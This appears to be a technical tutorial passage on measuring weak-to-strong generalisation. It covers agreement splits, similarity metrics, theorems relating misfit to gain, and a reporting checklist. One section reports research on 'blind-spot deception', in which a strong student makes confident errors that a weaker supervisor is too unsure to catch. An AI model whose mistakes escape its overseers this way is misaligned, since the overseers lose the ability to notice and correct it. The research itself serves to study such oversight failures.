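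The most direct test of whether a student overcomes its supervisor's systematic errors is to measure its accuracy on a recognisable group of questions that the supervisor usually gets wrong. If the supervisor mislabels 70% of long questions, averaging its labels within that group leads to the wrong answer. A student that gets most of the long questions right must be using something other than the average, such as knowledge from pretraining or patterns it learned on the shorter questions. Researchers need true labels to find these groups, but they use those labels only for evaluation.

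### Splitting agreement by whether the supervisor is right

Overall agreement doesn't show whether a student shares its supervisor's right answers or its mistakes. In this example, the supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the ceiling gets 82:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's 70 right answers kept | 62 | 56 |
| Supervisor's 30 mistakes copied | 18 | 24 |
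| Overall agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 62% |
| PGR | 0.33 | −0.67 |

Both students agree with the supervisor equally often, but Student A beats it and Student B does not.

When Burns and colleagues split agreement in this way on their language tasks, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. This is surprising, because training pushes every student to imitate the supervisor and a larger model has more capacity to do so. They saw the same trend when they measured fit to the wrong labels with cross-entropy loss. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. A lower learning rate for larger models could also have reduced copying.

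The confidence loss lowered the student's agreement with its supervisor mainly on the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of its most successful cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. This pattern is better evidence for the method than a higher PGR alone, because it shows the mechanism the method was designed to produce. A better cut-off or a lucky seed could raise PGR without it.

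A student can make the same mistake as its supervisor without copying it. Some questions are difficult for both models, and on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers are always the same. The ceiling model is a useful reference because it never saw the weak labels. Suppose it also misses 10 of the 30 questions the supervisor got wrong. Student A misses 18 of them, so perhaps 8 of those mistakes are due to imitation.

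*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes a general correction for agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. For Student A, the expected agreement is 0.70 × 0.74 + 0.30 × 0.26, or about 0.60, which gives $\kappa$ = 0.50. For Student B, $\kappa$ is 0.56, so raw agreement understates how similar its answers are to the supervisor's. The full version of the measure uses the models' probabilities as well as their final answers.

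The same paper measured the similarity, $\kappa$, between the supervisor and the untrained large model. Training helped most on tasks where the two were least similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between $\kappa$ and the gain. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, because the correlation weakened to −0.35, still statistically significant, after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the models. The correlation doesn't prove that dissimilarity causes the gain, but researchers can calculate $\kappa$ before training and use it to predict which tasks are likely to improve.

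The questions can be split further by whether the ceiling answered them correctly. Students averaged 71.9% accuracy on questions that the ceiling got right and the supervisor got wrong. The paper attributes this to elicitation, since the supervisor's answers couldn't have helped directly. Students were right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong, which the paper attributes to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

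The second figure needs a control, because another copy of the ceiling model trained with a different seed would also get some of those questions right by chance. If that copy scored 30% on them, only about 12 points could be attributed to the supervisor. If the transfer is real, though, a student could legitimately beat the ceiling. On average, at least one of the two models, ceiling or supervisor, answers 89.2% of questions correctly, almost 3 points more than the ceiling alone.

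### When disagreement guarantees a gain

The main theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* relates the student's improvement to its misfit, which is its error against the weak labels. The theorem covers regression, where models predict numbers. If $y$ is the true value and $w$ and $s$ are the supervisor's and student's predictions, then under certain conditions

$$E\big[(s-y)^2\big] \le E\big[(w-y)^2\big] - E\big[(s-w)^2\big]$$

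where $E$ is an average over all examples. The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, so the gain is at least as large as the misfit. With a supervisor error of 0.20 and a misfit of 0.05, the student's error can't exceed 0.15.

The theorem has these conditions:

- Any weighted average of two functions the student could learn is also a function it could learn. Mathematicians call such a set convex. A student that trains only its final linear layer meets this condition, but fully fine-tuned networks usually don't.
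- The student could represent the true answer exactly.
- Training finds the function closest to the supervisor's across the whole data distribution, and not just on a sample.

The proof treats the student's possible functions as a convex region that contains the truth, with the supervisor outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the supervisor. At that point, the lines to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the squared distance from the student to the supervisor plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

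The third condition matters for training recipes because a student that stops early or trains with a low learning rate may not have reached the nearest point. Some of its disagreement with the supervisor may then mean only that it hasn't learned the task, since even an untrained model can disagree with the supervisor a great deal. Misfit therefore can't establish that an early-stopped student has improved.

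A second version of the theorem allows a finite sample and a student that can't represent the truth exactly, but it adds error terms. The terms for sample size shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. The gain was close to the misfit in simulations and tests on predicting molecular properties.

The researchers also used the theorem to choose between eight supervisors for one of the molecule datasets. They picked the one with the lowest value of supervisor error minus misfit, and its student had the lowest true error of the eight. But that error was 1.07, while the simple formula predicted at most 0.90, and the other seven students also had higher errors than the formula allows. The terms that the simple formula leaves out were therefore large enough to matter.

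### Extensions to classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification and cross-entropy, which the original theorem doesn't cover. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to a wider family of losses that includes KL divergence. The guarantee applies when the student minimises reverse KL. The student's cross-entropy against the truth is then lower than the supervisor's by at least the remaining reverse KL between the two models.

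An ordinary linear classifier doesn't meet the convexity condition, because averaging the probabilities from two such classifiers usually gives probabilities that no single linear classifier can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of up to 100 classifiers on top of the frozen student. The theorem's error term shrinks with the square root of the number of classifiers.

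In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments on four language datasets with GPT-2 models, larger students had more misfit and lower test loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which can't happen under the simple theorem's assumptions. They traced much of this to the assumption that the student can represent the truth, because even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. When they measured errors against the best strong model instead of the true labels, the gain matched the misfit more closely. The theorem also applies only to loss, so it doesn't guarantee a higher PGR when PGR is calculated from accuracy.

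Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar guarantee for reverse KL in a regression setting, and for the usual direction of KL under an additional assumption. For classification, they add a lower limit on the student's error to the upper limit mentioned earlier, so the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models. A student that hardly disagrees with its supervisor therefore can't be much better or much worse, but a large disagreement doesn't show whether the student is better or worse.

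### Why disagreement alone proves nothing

Without the theorem's conditions, the relationship between disagreement and error has an additional term. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use an identity that holds for any student under squared error. In the notation used above, it is

$$E\big[(s-y)^2\big] = E\big[(w-y)^2\big] - E\big[(s-w)^2\big] - 2E\big[(y-s)(s-w)\big]$$

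The last term depends on whether the student moved towards the truth or away from it. Suppose the true value for one question is 1 and the supervisor predicts 0.6:

| | Student moves towards the truth | Student moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Student's prediction | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Supervisor's error | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Misfit | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Last term, including its sign | −0.08 | +0.24 |
| Student's error | 0.04 | 0.36 |

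Both students have the same misfit, but one has a quarter of the supervisor's error and the other has more than double it. The theorem's conditions ensure that the last term never adds to the error on average. When those conditions don't hold, researchers need true labels to calculate that term.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes an experiment in which the student's disagreement with its teacher was harmful. The researchers swapped the models' roles, so that an eight-layer network labelled data for a two-layer one. The labels were now nearly correct, and the student's misfit to them was about equal to the accuracy it lost. The researchers found the same pattern without the swap when they pretrained both networks on very little data. The larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one, which made it the weaker model.

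### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

Two students with the same PGR can differ in how confident they are when they are wrong. Osooli and colleagues studied mistakes in which the student is confident and the supervisor is close to undecided. These mistakes are hard to catch because the supervisor's answer doesn't clearly indicate an error. The researchers call them "blind-spot deception", although their measure doesn't test whether the model intends to mislead.

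Their data consist of pairs of chatbot replies, one of which people preferred. Their main analysis counts a mistake if the student scores the preferred reply below 0.25 and the supervisor scores it between 0.25 and 0.75. They trained Llama models on two datasets about harmlessness and helpfulness. The supervisor and the student were each trained by either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce replies that a reward model rates highly. This gave four training pipelines for each dataset.

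The proportion of student errors that met the definition ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%. It was highest where the student's confidence scores varied most, with a rank correlation of 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme setting. Osooli and colleagues suggest using this variance as an early warning, but they describe the evidence as exploratory because it comes from only eight settings.

Part of the correlation is probably arithmetic, because a student whose scores all lie near 0.5 can't make a confident mistake, while one with widely spread scores can make many. Variance also doesn't fully explain the blind-spot errors. On one dataset, the pipeline with the most blind-spot errors (16.2%) had a lower variance than another with 7.3%.

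In a test of training recipes, these errors are most useful when reported alongside PGR. Longer training or a higher learning rate may make a student more confident without making it more accurate. Comparing the proportion of errors that are confident across the cells of the matched grid would show whether a recipe that raises PGR also makes the remaining mistakes harder to notice. Researchers should also report the total number of errors, since the proportion can rise just because the student has corrected its less confident mistakes.

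### What to report and what to run first

A paper that reports an improvement in weak-to-strong generalisation should include:

- the scores of the supervisor, student and ceiling next to every PGR, and the untrained large model's zero-shot score
- the full recipe for all three trained models, including the learning-rate schedule and how often it updates
- the number of updates and learning rates tried for each method, and the labels used to choose between them
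- results for every seed, with the rule for selecting checkpoints
- the baseline's score under the new recipe
- agreement with the supervisor, separately for its right and wrong answers
- a result on new data, preferably of a somewhat different kind from the training data

Few groups can afford every test, but the cheapest ones are also among the most informative. A sensible order is:

1. Split agreement by whether the supervisor is right. This needs only saved predictions and the true test labels.
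2. Measure zero-shot and few-shot performance, which requires no training.
3. Train the baseline with the new recipe. If its PGR reaches the new method's score, the method has added nothing under that recipe.
4. Search for the best learning rate for each method on tuning tasks, and repeat the main comparison with new seeds.
5. Train students on random errors at the supervisor's error rate, and then on labels from a same-size supervisor.
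6. Run the new method with the old recipe to complete the grid, and repeat the comparison on other datasets and model pairs.

With a budget of 40 student runs, for example, researchers could use 12 to try three learning rates with two seeds per method, 20 for the main comparison with 10 seeds per method, and 8 for the two label controls with 4 seeds each. If PGR has a standard deviation of 0.1, the main comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13. It would probably miss the method effect of 0.05 in the first grid, but it would easily detect a recipe effect of 0.20 if the researchers used 10 of its 20 runs for the baseline with the old recipe.
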